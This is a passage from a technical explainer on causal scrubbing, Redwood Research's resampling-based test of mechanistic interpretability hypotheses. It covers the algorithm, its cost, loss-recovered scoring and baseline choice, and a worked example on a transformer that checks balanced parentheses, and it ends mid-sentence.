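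Redwood Research's published algorithm draws one random input for each receiving node and uses it for all of that node's unimportant parents. If the draw for A is (2, 9, 1), A receives both the 9 and the 1. B's unimportant inputs come from a second triple, and C's inputs come from a third.

Sampling every unimportant node separately isn't well defined, because the tester can divide the same network into nodes in different ways. An unimportant attention layer with 12 heads gets one random input if the whole layer is a node, but 12 if each head is a node. The network and the claim are the same in both cases, but the scores can differ. When the heads share an input, their outputs add up to the layer's real output on that input, so it doesn't matter whether the tester treats the layer as one node or 12. The score can still depend on how the rest of the network is divided, since splitting the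 node that receives these outputs in two would result in two random inputs instead of one.

The other reason for sharing is that it preserves some of the normal correlations between activations. Redwood's researchers think the network needs reasonably normal combinations of activations, although they aren't sure which correlations matter. If testers sampled separately by default, they would constantly have to add claims about which activations belong together, just to keep the loss from becoming very high.

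Testers can override the default. They can sample two unimportant activations separately by giving each its own constant-valued node in the interpretation graph, or they can require all the unimportant activations in the network to come from one input. Sampling separately makes the hypothesis more specific, but it doesn't always make the test harder to pass, because breaking up correlated errors can improve the score.

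### Matching the replacement to the claim

| Claim | Replacement |
|---|---|
| The network can do without everything this component writes | Zero |
| A constant can stand in for this component on this task | Mean over many inputs from the task |
| This component carries no relevant information about the input | Activation from any input in the dataset |
| This component carries only a particular feature | Activation from an input with the same value of the feature |
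| The network could perform this well without the component | The constant with the lowest loss |
| These components carry nothing relevant, even in new combinations | Activations from a separate input for each |

Choosing the dataset takes as much care as choosing the replacement. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using prompts that differ only slightly when looking for a circuit, and a wide range of prompts that varies everything in the hypothesis when confirming one. Miller and colleagues add that researchers should ablate connections rather than whole components when testing a claim about connections, and ablate at particular token positions when the claim is about those positions.

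A second ablation can often help show why a hypothesis failed. If mean ablation preserves performance but resampling lowers it, the network can do the task without the component's information but is sensitive to wrong information from it. The tester can then look for backups or for a feature the hypothesis missed. If resampling preserves performance but zero ablation lowers it, the component probably supplies something constant, like the character positions in the compiled transformer, and the tester can keep the claim that it carries no relevant information about the input.

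## Running the resampling from the output back to the input

A hypothesis usually permits many replacements, and causal scrubbing makes as many of them as it can in each run of the network. In an ordinary computational graph, these replacements interfere with each other. Under the three-number hypothesis, the first number matters to node A but not to node B, so the test should be able to give B a random first number without changing A's. But both nodes read the number from $z_1$, so changing it for one changes it for the other.

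### One copy of the input for every path

Redwood Research gets round this by treeifying the model graph, which means rewriting it so that every path from input to output has its own copy of the input. If a node feeds several others, the treeified model has a separate copy of that node, and of everything upstream of it, for each one. The network in the example has ten paths. Nine of them take one of the three numbers through A, B or C to D, and the tenth takes the label straight to the loss:

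```
loss
├── y                 copy 1
└── D
    ├── A
    │   ├── z1        copy 2
    │   ├── z2        copy 3
    │   └── z3        copy 4
    ├── B
    │   ├── z1        copy 5
    │   ├── z2        copy 6
    │   └── z3        copy 7
    └── C
        ├── z1        copy 8
        ├── z2        copy 9
        └── z3        copy 10
```

When all ten copies hold the same item, the treeified model has exactly the same loss as the original model. The tester can also put different items in different copies. Replacing an activation is then equivalent to changing the copies upstream of it.

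The hypothesis permits two types of replacement. One type uses an item that gives an interpretation node the same value as the original item. For example, (5, 6, 7, True) and (8, 0, 4, True) give the same values at both A′ and D′. To replace A's activation on the first item, the tester puts the second item in copies 2, 3 and 4 and leaves the first item in the other seven. To replace D's activation, the tester puts the second item in copies 2 to 10.

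The other type applies to inputs that are unimportant under the hypothesis. These inputs can come from any item in the dataset. In the tree, they are copies 3 and 4 under A, 5 and 7 under B, and 8 to 10 under C.

Causal scrubbing makes the fullest set of permitted swaps, which may not be the most damaging set. Miller and colleagues point out that it therefore resamples activations both inside and outside the circuit, unlike the mean-ablation test of the indirect-object circuit, which replaces only activations outside it.

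### The algorithm

The published algorithm works back from the output towards the input one path at a time. This has the same effect as building the tree, which the algorithm never does.

1. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset. Start at the output node, with the reference input as the current item.
2. If the node is the input node, return the current item.
3. Otherwise, sort the node's parents in $G$ into important and unimportant ones. A parent is important if its edge into this node has a counterpart in $I$.
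4. For each important parent, draw a random item on which the parent's interpretation node has the same value as on the current item. Go to step 2 for that parent, with the new item as its current item, and keep the activation that comes back.
5. Draw one random item for all the unimportant parents together, and take their ordinary activations on it.
6. Compute the node from the activations collected in steps 4 and 5, and return the result.
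7. The value that comes back at the output node is the loss for one run. Repeat from step 1 many times and average.

In pseudocode, with `n` standing for a node of $I$ and `c(n)` for the matching node of $G$:

```
scrubbed_average(runs):
    losses = []
    repeat runs times:
        reference = random item from D
        append scrub(output node of I, reference) to losses
    return mean of losses

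scrub(n, item):
    if n is the input node of I:
        return item
    spare = random item from D
    values = {}
    for each parent p of c(n) in G:
        if n has a parent m in I with c(m) = p:
            match = random item from D where m has the value it has on item
            values[p] = scrub(m, match)
        else:
            values[p] = ordinary activation of p on spare
    return c(n) computed from values
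```

The matching condition requires the new item to agree on the parent's interpretation node, not the current node's. The pseudocode in the separate write-up by Chan and colleagues mistakenly checks the current node, but the published post corrects this. The mistake could make a correct hypothesis fail. When the OR is true, A might receive an item like (1, 8, 0) and B an item like (8, 1, 0). The OR is true on both items, but A's check fails on its item and B's check fails on its item, so D would wrongly output false.

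The new item also has to agree with the current item, which is usually no longer the reference input. By the time the recursion reaches A, it has already replaced D's item, and the new item for A has to agree with that replacement.

In *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Geiger and colleagues restate the procedure in a form that gives different results for unimportant nodes. Their version draws a separate random input for each unimportant connection and continues to do so upstream. Node C would therefore run on three numbers from three different triples, whereas in Redwood's version C has its ordinary activation on one real triple. The two versions can produce different scores for the same hypothesis, so anyone reporting a score should state which one they used.

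### One run by hand

Suppose the reference input is (5, 6, 7, True). The table lists every draw in one possible run. The dataset has 1,000 items, one for each triple of digits.

| Drawn for | Condition | Items that qualify | Item drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label $y$ | the label is true, as in the reference | 840 | (1, 8, 0, True) |
| D | the OR is true, as in the reference | 840 | (9, 2, 6, True) |
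| C | none | 1,000 | (0, 3, 8, False) |
| A | the first number is above 3, as in D's item | 600 | (4, 1, 5, True) |
| $z_1$ at A | the first number is 4, as in A's item | 100 | (4, 7, 7, True) |
| $z_2$ and $z_3$ at A | none | 1,000 | (2, 9, 1, True) |
| B | the second number is 3 or less, as in D's item | 400 | (7, 0, 2, True) |
| $z_2$ at B | the second number is 0, as in B's item | 100 | (3, 0, 9, False) |
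| $z_1$ and $z_3$ at B | none | 1,000 | (6, 5, 3, True) |

The second number was above 3 in the reference input, but B's item must now have a second number of 3 or less. This is allowed because D's item only had to make the OR true, and (9, 2, 6) does that through the first number alone. From there on, the items for A and B have to match (9, 2, 6).

The recursion then computes the activations. A takes its first number from (4, 7, 7) and the other two from (2, 9, 1), so it runs on (4, 9, 1). B runs on (6, 0, 3) and C on (0, 3, 8). If the hypothesis is right, A's activation means yes, B's means no, C's makes no difference, and D outputs true. The output node compares D's output with the label, which is also true, so the loss is low.

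The reference input only fixed the label and the value of the OR, and none of its three numbers reached the network. The items drawn for D, A and B only set conditions for later draws and never entered the network either. The ten copies held six different items.

A single run proves little. Take the rival network described earlier, in which A checks whether either of the first two numbers is above 3 and D copies A. On the draws above, A receives (4, 9, 1), and the rival also correctly outputs true. It goes wrong only when A's first number is 3 or less, because it then depends on a random second number:

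- The label is true in 84% of runs. In two sevenths of those, D's item has a first number of 3 or less, and the random second number is also 3 or less with probability 0.4. The network then wrongly outputs false, which happens in 0.84 × 2/7 × 0.4 = 9.6% of all runs.
- The label is false in 16% of runs. The random second number is above 3 with probability 0.6, and the network then wrongly outputs true, in 0.16 × 0.6 = 9.6% of all runs.

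The rival's accuracy therefore falls from 100% to 80.8%, which is lower than the 84% it would get by always answering true. Twenty runs would still all come out right about 1.4% of the time. With 1,000 runs, the standard error of the measured accuracy is only about 1.2 percentage points, so the failure is clear.

### What the random draws preserve

The draws scramble a great deal, so it isn't obvious what they leave intact. To clarify this, Chan and colleagues describe the algorithm equivalently as a probability distribution over the inputs of the treeified model. This description applies once the tester has given the two graphs the same shape by merging each node's unimportant parents and adding constant-valued nodes to $I$ for them.

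In this description, each node of the treeified $I$ receives the same joint distribution of values from its parents as it would if a single ordinary item ran through the whole graph. Causal scrubbing produces the maximum-entropy distribution with that property. Entropy measures how unpredictable a random draw is, so maximizing it preserves the relationships the hypothesis calls for and no others.

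In the example, D′ normally receives yes from both A′ and B′ with probability 0.36, yes from only one of them with probability 0.48, and no from both with probability 0.16. These probabilities stay the same in the scrubbed runs, but whether A's first number is a 4 or a 9 is no longer related to the numbers that B receives.

The proof that parent values keep their usual distribution works back from the output. The reference input is an ordinary draw from the dataset. Suppose the item at some node is also distributed like an ordinary draw. The algorithm draws a new item from the class that this item belongs to at a parent's interpretation node. Since the class comes up with its usual frequency and so does each item within it, the new item is also distributed like an ordinary draw. For example, the chance that D's item is (9, 2, 6) is 0.84 × 1/840 = 1/1,000, the same as for any other triple.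 The new items keep the parent values of the current item, so the node receives the usual joint distribution of those values.

For the entropy result, imagine a line that cuts across the tree and separates the inputs from the output. At first the line crosses only the edges into the output node, where the distribution is already fixed. Now move it past one node towards the inputs. Let $v$ be the node's value, $p$ the values of its parents and $r$ all the other values on the line. Because $p$ determines $v$,

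$$H(p, r) = H(v, r) + H(p) - H(v) - \mathrm{MI}(p; r \mid v)$$

where $H$ is entropy and $\mathrm{MI}$ is mutual information, the amount that $p$ and $r$ reveal about each other once $v$ is known. The terms $H(p)$ and $H(v)$ are fixed by the first result, and $H(v, r)$ was already as large as possible before the line moved. Mutual information can't be negative, so the best possible value for the last term is zero. It is zero here, because the algorithm chooses $p$ using nothing but $v$. Moving the line past every node in turn extends the result to the inputs. When the set of possible inputs is finite, only one distribution reaches the maximum.

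The example shows that a hypothesis may preserve little of the relationship between the items. A random item from a dataset of 1,000 has about 9.97 bits of entropy, so six independent items have 59.8 bits. The six items in a scrubbed run have 59.2 bits. The missing 0.63 bits is the entropy of the label, because the only relationship left between the items is that the label agrees with the OR of the two checks. In the intact network, all ten copies hold the same item, so the total is 9.97 bits.

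These results are about values in the interpretation graph, so they don't rule out the new combinations of activations that resampling can create.

### Cost

The algorithm visits a node once for each path from that node to the output that is important under the hypothesis. In the worst case, the number of these paths grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation graph, as a Redwood researcher confirmed in the comments on the main post.

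Transformers are close to the worst case because every layer reads from all the earlier ones. A path can go through a layer or skip it, so each layer doubles the number of paths. GPT-2 small has 24 layers, counting attention and MLP layers separately. Even if each layer is a single node and the tester ignores token positions, the graph has 2²⁴ paths, or almost 17 million. Each path needs part of a forward pass (one run of the network from input to output), which is why *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) calls causal scrubbing impractical for somewhat complicated hypotheses. That paper's search method needs less compute because it considers only hypotheses in which a path either matters completely or doesn't matter at all.

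The amount of computation depends more on the hypothesis than on the network. The recursion stops at every unimportant parent, where it needs only an ordinary activation that the tester can compute in advance. Redwood's most detailed hypothesis about its parentheses checker combined up to 51 inputs in one run: four for each of two attention heads, 42 for a third head and one for everything else. This is easy to compute on a small transformer, but testing a hypothesis that kept every connection in GPT-2 small would be impractical.

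### When no other input matches

Step 4 of the algorithm assumes that the dataset contains other items with the right value. If $k$ equally likely items have that value, the draw returns the original item with probability $1/k$. This is 1% when $k$ is 100, but when $k$ is 1 the draw always returns the original item, so nothing is replaced.

The algorithm gives no warning when this occurs. It puts the original item back, and the preserved performance counts in the hypothesis's favour, so a hypothesis can score well because the dataset was too small to test it. The tester can detect this by recording, for each node, how often a draw returns the item it started from.

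The problem arises quickly with detailed features. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a feature that records three consecutive tokens has 125 trillion possible values. Some three-token sequences are common enough to find again, but most are not.

Part of the difficulty is how the tester looks for matches. The simplest method is rejection sampling, drawing random items and discarding those that don't match. This takes fewer than two draws on average when 60% of items match, but a million when only one in a million does. Sorting the dataset by feature value beforehand speeds up the search but doesn't add matches to the dataset. Redwood Research notes that this limit goes away if the tester can generate matching items directly. For a dataset built from templates, such as the indirect-object sentences, a program can write a new sentence with the repeated name in the required position. The generated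 items must be as varied as real ones with the same value, or the guarantee about usual distributions no longer holds.

### Weighted swaps for continuous features

Continuous features almost never match exactly. One way to handle this is to split an activation into a prediction and an error term, but a more direct way is to accept approximate matches. Redwood Research has experimented with a generalised version of causal scrubbing in which the hypothesis gives each possible swap a probability, instead of making some swaps equally likely and forbidding the rest.

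For instance, a hypothesis could weight each candidate by how close its feature value $b'$ is to the current value $b$:

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{(b - b')^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

If $b$ is 0.501 and $\sigma$ is 0.05, an item with the value 0.502 has a weight of almost 1, while an item with the value 0.601 has a weight of 0.14. The algorithm would draw the closer one about seven times as often. A very small $\sigma$ brings back exact matching, and a very large one gives all items nearly the same weight, as if the feature were unimportant.

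This makes the set of hypotheses continuous, so a tester could search it by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. However, Redwood's researchers hadn't settled how to combine two hypotheses. In the original version, the natural rule is to permit a swap only if both hypotheses permit it. With weights, several rules are possible. For example, if two hypotheses give a swap weights of 0.5 and 0.4, the combined weight could be their product, 0.2, or the smaller weight, 0.4. Both rules match the original when every weight is 0 or 1, and the researchers found no obvious reason to prefer any one option.

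Approximate matching also weakens the theory, because the items at each node would no longer be distributed like ordinary draws from the dataset. With the weights above, items in crowded parts of the feature's range are close to many others, so the algorithm would draw them more often than their share of the dataset. Small mismatches could also build up over several layers of replacements, making it harder to tell a wrong hypothesis from a loose $\sigma$.

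### Existing code

Tao Lin wrote the software for Redwood's experiments, and Redwood later released it with teaching material from REMIX, its programme on mechanistic interpretability. One of the researchers advised people to write their own version instead, because the released software was probably more trouble than it was worth. The algorithm is short, and one reader wrote a limited version over a weekend and got it to work on a single example.

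Anyone who writes a new version can check it with two hypotheses whose results are known in advance. If $I$ has every node and edge of $G$ and each node keeps the whole input, every item matches only itself, so the average loss over the whole dataset must equal the original. If $I$ contains only the label and the loss, the network's prediction always comes from a random item, so the result must equal the average loss with shuffled labels.

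A newer toolkit includes a script for this, documented on a page called *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*. The script resamples each node from a compatible input, but it measures how far the scrubbed model's output probabilities are from the original ones, not how much the loss changes, so its results are not comparable with Redwood's. The documentation's example command runs the test on 20 prompts from the indirect-object task, which is very few for resampling. If a feature took ten values equally often, each prompt would have only one other prompt to swap with.

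## Scoring the result with loss recovered

The average loss that causal scrubbing returns means little alone. A loss of 0.5 would be excellent for a model that predicts the next word of ordinary text, but poor for one that checks parentheses almost perfectly. Redwood Research therefore converts the loss into a percentage, called loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{model}}} \times 100\%$$

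The intact model scores 100% and the baseline scores 0%. If the intact model has a loss of 2, the baseline 5 and the scrubbed model 3, the hypothesis recovers (5 − 3)/(5 − 2), or 67%.

The results table for the parentheses checker uses a slightly different formula, which divides the added loss by the baseline loss and subtracts the result from one. The two formulas agree there because the intact model's loss is only 0.0003. If the intact model's loss were 2 and the baseline loss 5, the second formula would give the baseline a score of 40% instead of 0%, so it is reliable only when the intact model's loss is close to zero.

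### Scores above 100% and below zero

Chan and colleagues warn that the percentage isn't very meaningful as a fraction. In the example above, a scrubbed loss of 1.7 gives 110%, and a scrubbed loss of 5.6 gives −20%. A score above 100% means the swaps improved the model's average performance. A negative score means the swaps raised the loss above the baseline, for instance because unusual combinations of activations led to confident wrong answers.

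A score of 110% is no better than one of 90%. In a comment on *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, Shlegeris describes causal scrubbing as computing what a hypothesis predicts. On this view, the scrubbed loss is a prediction of the model's real loss, and it can be too high or too low. It predicts only the average loss, so a hypothesis can score 100% even if the outputs on individual examples change.

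### Why the baseline uses shuffled labels

To get the baseline loss, Redwood's researchers keep the model's outputs but pair each one with the label of a randomly chosen example. This gives the loss under the hypothesis that the model's outputs are unrelated to its inputs. They chose this baseline because they wanted to explain why the model makes its guesses, and someone with no idea why it makes them could propose that hypothesis.

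Shuffling produces a higher loss than sensible guessing. Someone who couldn't see the input but knew that 80% of labels are true would give "true" a probability of 80% every time. A shuffled model instead uses predictions made for other examples. These are often confident, and log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

The loss that counts as 0% can differ between studies. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* sets 0% at the loss when the induction heads' outputs come from other texts, so its percentages aren't comparable with those for the parentheses checker.

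### A score worked out by hand

Redwood Research gives no score for its three-number example, but one is easy to calculate if the numbers are independent, uniform digits from 0 to 9. Suppose that node A actually checks whether the first number is above 4, while B still checks whether the second is above 3. The tester keeps the old hypothesis, in which A checks whether the first number is above 3, so the explanation is wrong only about how A treats a 4. The performance measure is the error rate, which is zero for the original network because the labels are its own outputs.

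The network outputs true unless both checks fail, which happens with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so 80% of labels are true. After shuffling, the output and the label disagree in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of cases, which is the baseline.

The hypothesis goes wrong on triples in which the first number is 4 and the second is 3 or less. The network outputs false on them, but the OR in the interpretation graph is true. They make up 4% of all triples, or 1 in 21 of those for which the OR is true. When the OR is true for the reference input, two things follow:

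- The label is false with probability 1/21.
- The scrubbed network outputs false with probability 1/21, whatever the label is, because the test may feed A a 4 in place of a higher number.

The output and the label therefore disagree with probability 2 × 1/21 × 20/21, or 9.1%. When the OR is false, both are always false. Since the OR is true in 84% of runs, the scrubbed error rate is 0.84 × 9.1% = 7.6%, and the score is

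$$\frac{32 - 7.6}{32 - 0} \approx 76\%$$

So an explanation that is almost right loses about a quarter of the available score. Always answering true gives an error rate of 20% and a score of 37.5%. A hypothesis that leaves out A also scores 37.5%. It fails only when the second number is 3 or less, and then the random activation from A gives the wrong answer half the time.

### How the baseline flatters a score

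The error rate ignores confidence, but the usual log loss depends on it heavily. Suppose the network in the example assigns the same probability to its chosen answer on every input, and keeps that confidence when scrubbed. A constant guess of 80% true has a log loss of 0.50 regardless. The other losses change with the network's confidence:

| Probability the network gives its answer | Intact loss | Scrubbed loss | Shuffled loss | Score of the hypothesis | Score of the constant guess |
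|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.81 | 76% | 44% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.36 | 1.48 | 76% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.53 | 2.21 | 76% | 77% |
| 99.99% | 0.0001 | 0.70 | 2.95 | 76% | 83% |

The hypothesis and the network's answers are the same in every row. Yet at 99.9% confidence, a guess that ignores the input scores higher than the hypothesis, because the shuffled baseline's loss has become so high that almost any cautious guess scores well against it.

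The parentheses checker is an extreme case. Only 26% of the sequences in the test set are balanced, so shuffling pairs an output with the wrong label about 38% of the time. The shuffled loss is 4.30, so the average loss on a mismatch is about 11, equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of roughly 1 in 70,000.

Redwood's most detailed hypothesis about this model had a scrubbed loss of 1.22 and a score of 72%. One of the method's authors later pointed out in a comment that a constant guess at the base rate does better:

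$$-0.26 \ln 0.26 - 0.74 \ln 0.74 = 0.573$$

On the same scale, the constant guess scores about 87%. Of the nine hypotheses in the study's results table, only four had a lower loss than this guess, and only one of those by more than two standard errors.

Changing the baseline doesn't alter the ranking of hypotheses within a study, but it stretches or shrinks the gaps between them. If $m$ is the intact model's loss, $s$ the score with baseline $b$, and $s'$ the score with baseline $b'$, with both scores written as fractions, then

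$$1 - s' = (1 - s)\,\frac{b - m}{b' - m}$$

For the parentheses checker, replacing the shuffled baseline with the constant guess multiplies each score's distance from 100% by about 7.5. The hypothesis that scored 72% drops to −113%, and the best one, with a loss of 0.30, drops from 93% to 48%.

### The defence and Tao Lin's objection

The author who raised the comparison still considered the explanation meaningful. The parentheses checker is very confident, and resampling preserves the variance of its activations, so the scrubbed model keeps much of that confidence when it is wrong, which increases its loss. A constant guess avoids this penalty because it is never confident. The author expected the scrubbed model to do much better than the constant guess after a simple recalibration fitted to make its probabilities more accurate. The author conceded that the original post should probably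 have included the comparison.

The published accuracy figures support part of this defence. The scrubbed model was right 82% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced" and 61% after shuffling. If it assigned a probability of 82% to each of its answers, its loss would fall from 1.22 to about 0.47, below the constant guess's 0.573. So the explanation preserves information that a constant guess lacks. But "much better" is harder to justify, because 0.47 is only 18% of the way from the constant guess's loss to the intact model's. A recalibration that also used differences in the scrubbed model's confidence might improve on that.

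A reader could fairly describe the same experiment with any of these numbers:

| Measure | What counts as 0% | Score of the most detailed hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | Shuffled labels | 72% |
| Log loss | Constant guess | −113% |
| Log loss after setting every verdict to 82% | Constant guess | 18% |
| Accuracy | Shuffled labels | 54% |
| Accuracy | Constant guess | 31% |

Tao Lin, who wrote the software for the experiments, was not persuaded by the defence. In a reply listed in *All of Tao Lin's Comments + Replies*, Lin doesn't object to evaluating models in ways that make them worse than "rocks" (models that ignore their input), but argues that nobody else should be expected to care about such numbers without very extensive justification, including adversarial tests of the hypothesis. On the question of reporting, Lin's argument is stronger. The defence explains well why a true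 but incomplete explanation could score below a constant guess, but a false one could too, and the percentage doesn't distinguish between them.

### What a middling score means

The main post described the explanation of the parentheses checker as reasonably, but not completely, accurate. A few months later, Shlegeris wrote in the comments that they had made a substantial mistake in believing they knew how to interpret such numbers, and credited Lin and others with pressing the point. Shlegeris no longer knew whether a middling result meant that an explanation was basically wrong, or mostly right but missing some minor factors.

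Very different failures can produce the same average loss. A loss of 1.22 could come from a model that gives the correct answer a probability of 30% on every input, in which case the explanation may have missed something that affects all of them. It could also come from a model that is nearly certain of the correct answer on 89% of inputs and badly wrong on the other 11%, in which case the explanation may be missing one special case.

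Shlegeris would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored around 95% as basically correct. Redwood's scores were too low for that, so Shlegeris proposed treating the explanations as partially correct and asking how useful partial correctness is. The explanations could be anywhere from already good enough for work on AI alignment to so incomplete that they are basically useless for it.

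Even 95% can't serve as a general threshold. For the parentheses checker, 95% corresponds to a loss of about 0.215, which is only 62% on the scale that starts from the constant guess. In the three-number example, where the network makes no mistakes, it corresponds to an error rate of 1.6%.

Shlegeris proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them. A good explanation might help a researcher construct inputs that fool the model, or distinguish cases where the model reaches its answer by different mechanisms. Researchers would still use the causal scrubbing score as a target while searching for explanations, but would judge the project by whether the explanations they found worked for these purposes. Shlegeris compared this with language models, which developers train to predict text but evaluate largely on whether they can write plausible completions. Chan and colleagues had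 already recommended such checks in a footnote, including predicting a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

Downstream tests don't require choosing a baseline, because an input either fools the model or doesn't. But they are less useful for locating a mistake in an explanation. If an attempt to fool the model fails, the explanation may be wrong, or the researcher may not have found the right input. The scrubbed loss at least changes when the researcher corrects one part of the explanation.

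### What to report beside the percentage

Reporting the intact, scrubbed and baseline losses lets readers recalculate the score with any other baseline. It also shows when a model has lost much of its ability despite a high score. Suppose a language model has an intact loss of 2, a scrubbed loss of 3 and a baseline loss of 13. The score is 91%, but the typical probability given to the correct word has fallen from 13.5% to 5%. Accuracy is also worth reporting when the task has definite answers, since it distinguishes wrong answers from misplaced confidence.

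One possible baseline is a constant guess, which uses the base rate of each label for a classifier and the overall frequency of each token for a language model. Token frequency is a very weak baseline, so comparing the scrubbed model to a smaller intact model with the same loss gives a better idea of how much ability the explanation accounts for.

**Sampling error.** Redwood used 2,000 scrubbed runs for each hypothesis about the parentheses checker. The standard error was 0.07 for the loss of 1.22 and 0.12 for the shuffled loss of 4.30. If the two errors are independent, the 72% loss recovered has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. Two other hypotheses had losses of 0.55 and 0.53, each with a standard error of 0.04, so the difference is too small to favor either. Testers can make such comparisons more precise by reusing the same random draws. The induction-heads study did this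 by pairing each example with one replacement text and keeping that pair in every experiment.

In the three-number example, a tester who sees only the 76% for "above 3" can't tell that the threshold is wrong. The correct threshold, "above 4", scores 100%. But "above 5" is also wrong and scores 79%, so a hypothesis can outscore a rival hypothesis and still be wrong. With 1,000 runs each, the standard error of the difference between 76% and 79% is about 3.6 points, too large to rank the two, while 20,000 runs each would separate them clearly. The rival should be about as specific as the original hypothesis, since a vaguer one can score higher for that reason alone. One useful rival is the same hypothesis with one component declared unimportant. If the score barely falls, the original result was little evidence for the tester's claim about that component.

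## Worked example: a transformer that checks balanced parentheses

Redwood Research's parentheses checker is a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The string `(())()` is balanced because each open parenthesis has its own closing parenthesis later in the string. The string `())(()` is not balanced, although it has three of each. The researchers had already analysed the model by hand and formed a detailed hypothesis about how it worked, so they could test how much of that hypothesis was correct.

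### The model and the data

The model has three layers with two attention heads each. The heads can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones, unlike those in most language models. An input has a start marker at position 0, then up to 40 parentheses, then an end marker. The model classifies the input using the residual stream at position 0, so any information about the parentheses has to reach that position through an attention head.

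About 92% of the 100,000 training strings were random strings of even length, about 26% of them balanced. The rest were special cases, such as strings of odd length, and tricky strings that had been adversarial examples for other models. The researchers used only random strings for causal scrubbing, on which the model has a loss of 0.0003 and an accuracy of 99.99%. They wanted to explain the model's low loss, which is hard to do with adversarial strings because the model struggles with them. Each score is an average over 2,000 scrubbed runs, with inputs drawn from a pool of 100,000 strings.

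### The proposed algorithm

A simple way to check a string is to read it from right to left and track the nesting depth, adding one at each `)` and subtracting one at each `(`. A balanced string passes two tests:

- **Equal-count test:** the depth is back to zero at the left end, so there are as many open parentheses as closed ones.
- **Horizon test:** the depth is never negative along the way.

Scanning from left to right would work equally well. This model probably scans from right to left because it produces its output at the left end of the sequence.

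According to the researchers' explanation, the model tracks a proportion instead of a depth. Let $p_i$ be the proportion of open parentheses from position $i$ to the end of the string. A depth of zero corresponds to $p_i = 0.5$, and a negative depth to $p_i > 0.5$. For `())(()` the values are:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parenthesis | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
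| Depth | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| $p_i$ | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |

The string passes the equal-count test but fails the horizon test at position 4.

The model also checks whether the first parenthesis is open, though this check is logically redundant. If a string starts with `)` and the depth ends at zero, the depth one step earlier must have been −1, so the string fails the horizon test anyway. The same heads seem to handle this check and the equal-count test, so the researchers combined them into one test, which a string passes if its counts are equal and it starts with `(`.

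They assigned the steps to parts of the model as follows:

- Head 0.0 computes the proportions. At each position it attends about equally to that position and all later ones, and it writes in opposite directions for open and closed parentheses.
- The MLP layers 0 and 1 turn the proportions into yes-or-no results, for the combined test at position 1 and for the horizon test at every position.
- Heads 1.0 and 2.0 copy the result of the combined test from position 1 to position 0.
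- Head 2.1 checks that the horizon test passed at every position and writes the result to position 0.

This plan suits the architecture. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes how to build a two-layer transformer by hand for the same task. One head computes a running balance by attending equally to every token so far, a feed-forward network flags violations, and a head in the second layer adds up the flags. That makes the explanation plausible, but a trained model could still work differently.

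The researchers had reason to doubt parts of their account before scrubbing. They had estimated how heads 2.0 and 2.1 each influence the verdict by keeping one head's output and taking the other terms of the final sum from random strings. Head 2.0 gave an "unbalanced" signal on about half of the strings that fail only the horizon test, though under their account it should have given a "balanced" one. Head 2.1 sometimes gave a "balanced" signal on strings that fail both tests.

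### The results

| Experiment | Claim | Loss ± standard error | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | – | 0.0003 | 100% | 99.99% |
| Shuffled labels | – | 4.30 ± 0.12 | 0% | 61% |
| 1a | Heads 1.0 and 2.0 do the equal-count test, head 2.1 the horizon test | 0.52 ± 0.04 | 88% | 88% |
| 1b | 1a with the combined test for heads 1.0 and 2.0 | 0.30 ± 0.03 | 93% | 91% |
| 2a | 1b plus what heads 1.0 and 2.0 read | 0.55 ± 0.04 | 88% | 87% |
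| 2b | 2a plus how head 0.0 encodes the proportion | 0.53 ± 0.04 | 88% | 87% |
| 3a | 1b with a separate input to head 2.1 at each position | 0.97 ± 0.06 | 77% | 85% |
| 3b | 3a with a corrected proportion | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 84% | 88% |
| 4 | 2b and 3b together | 1.22 ± 0.07 | 72% | 82% |

The study also includes two variants of 3a, called 3c and 3d, whose scores rose for reasons that the researchers considered illegitimate.

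### Experiments 1a and 1b: three heads and two tests

Experiment 1a covers only what the three heads add directly to the residual stream at position 0. The researchers redrew the model with one node for each head and a single node for all the other terms in the final sum. The hypothesis does not specify how the heads get their information.

One run uses five strings. The reference string supplies only the label. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 each take their output from a separate random string with the same equal-count result as the reference, and head 2.1 takes its output from a random string with the same horizon result. Everything else comes from a fifth string, chosen at random with no condition.

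The hypothesis recovered 88% of the loss, but the scrubbed model was strongly biased toward answering "unbalanced". Its average loss was 0.25 on unbalanced reference inputs and 1.31 on balanced ones.

The check on the first parenthesis accounts for much of this. Suppose the reference is `(())`. Under 1a, head 2.0 may take its output from `)(()`, because that string also has equal numbers of open and closed parentheses. But it starts with a closed parenthesis, so the real head signals "unbalanced" even though the reference is balanced.

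Experiment 1b replaces the equal-count test with the combined test, which changes the permitted swaps in two ways. Balanced references can no longer receive outputs from strings like `)(()`, which should lower their loss if the new claim is right. Unbalanced references can now receive those outputs, which should raise their loss if such strings produce weaker "unbalanced" signals than other failures do. The loss on balanced references halved to 0.65, the loss on unbalanced ones fell slightly to 0.18, and the score rose to 93%.

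### How correlated features hide mistakes

The researchers pointed out that people could tell 1a used the wrong feature only by comparing it with 1b. Its score of 88% was as good as several later ones. The two tests agree on most strings, so most of the swaps that 1a permits are harmless even though its claim is false.

A simple case shows how forgiving causal scrubbing is here. Suppose a network has one component, which detects feature A and outputs the result, and a tester claims that it detects feature B. Let each feature be true half the time, let the two disagree on a fraction $d$ of inputs, equally often in each direction, and let the labels be the network's own outputs. The test swaps inputs that agree on B. The output then changes only if A and B disagree on exactly one of the two inputs, which has probability $2d(1-d)$. Shuffled labels give an error rate of one half, so the score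 on error rates is

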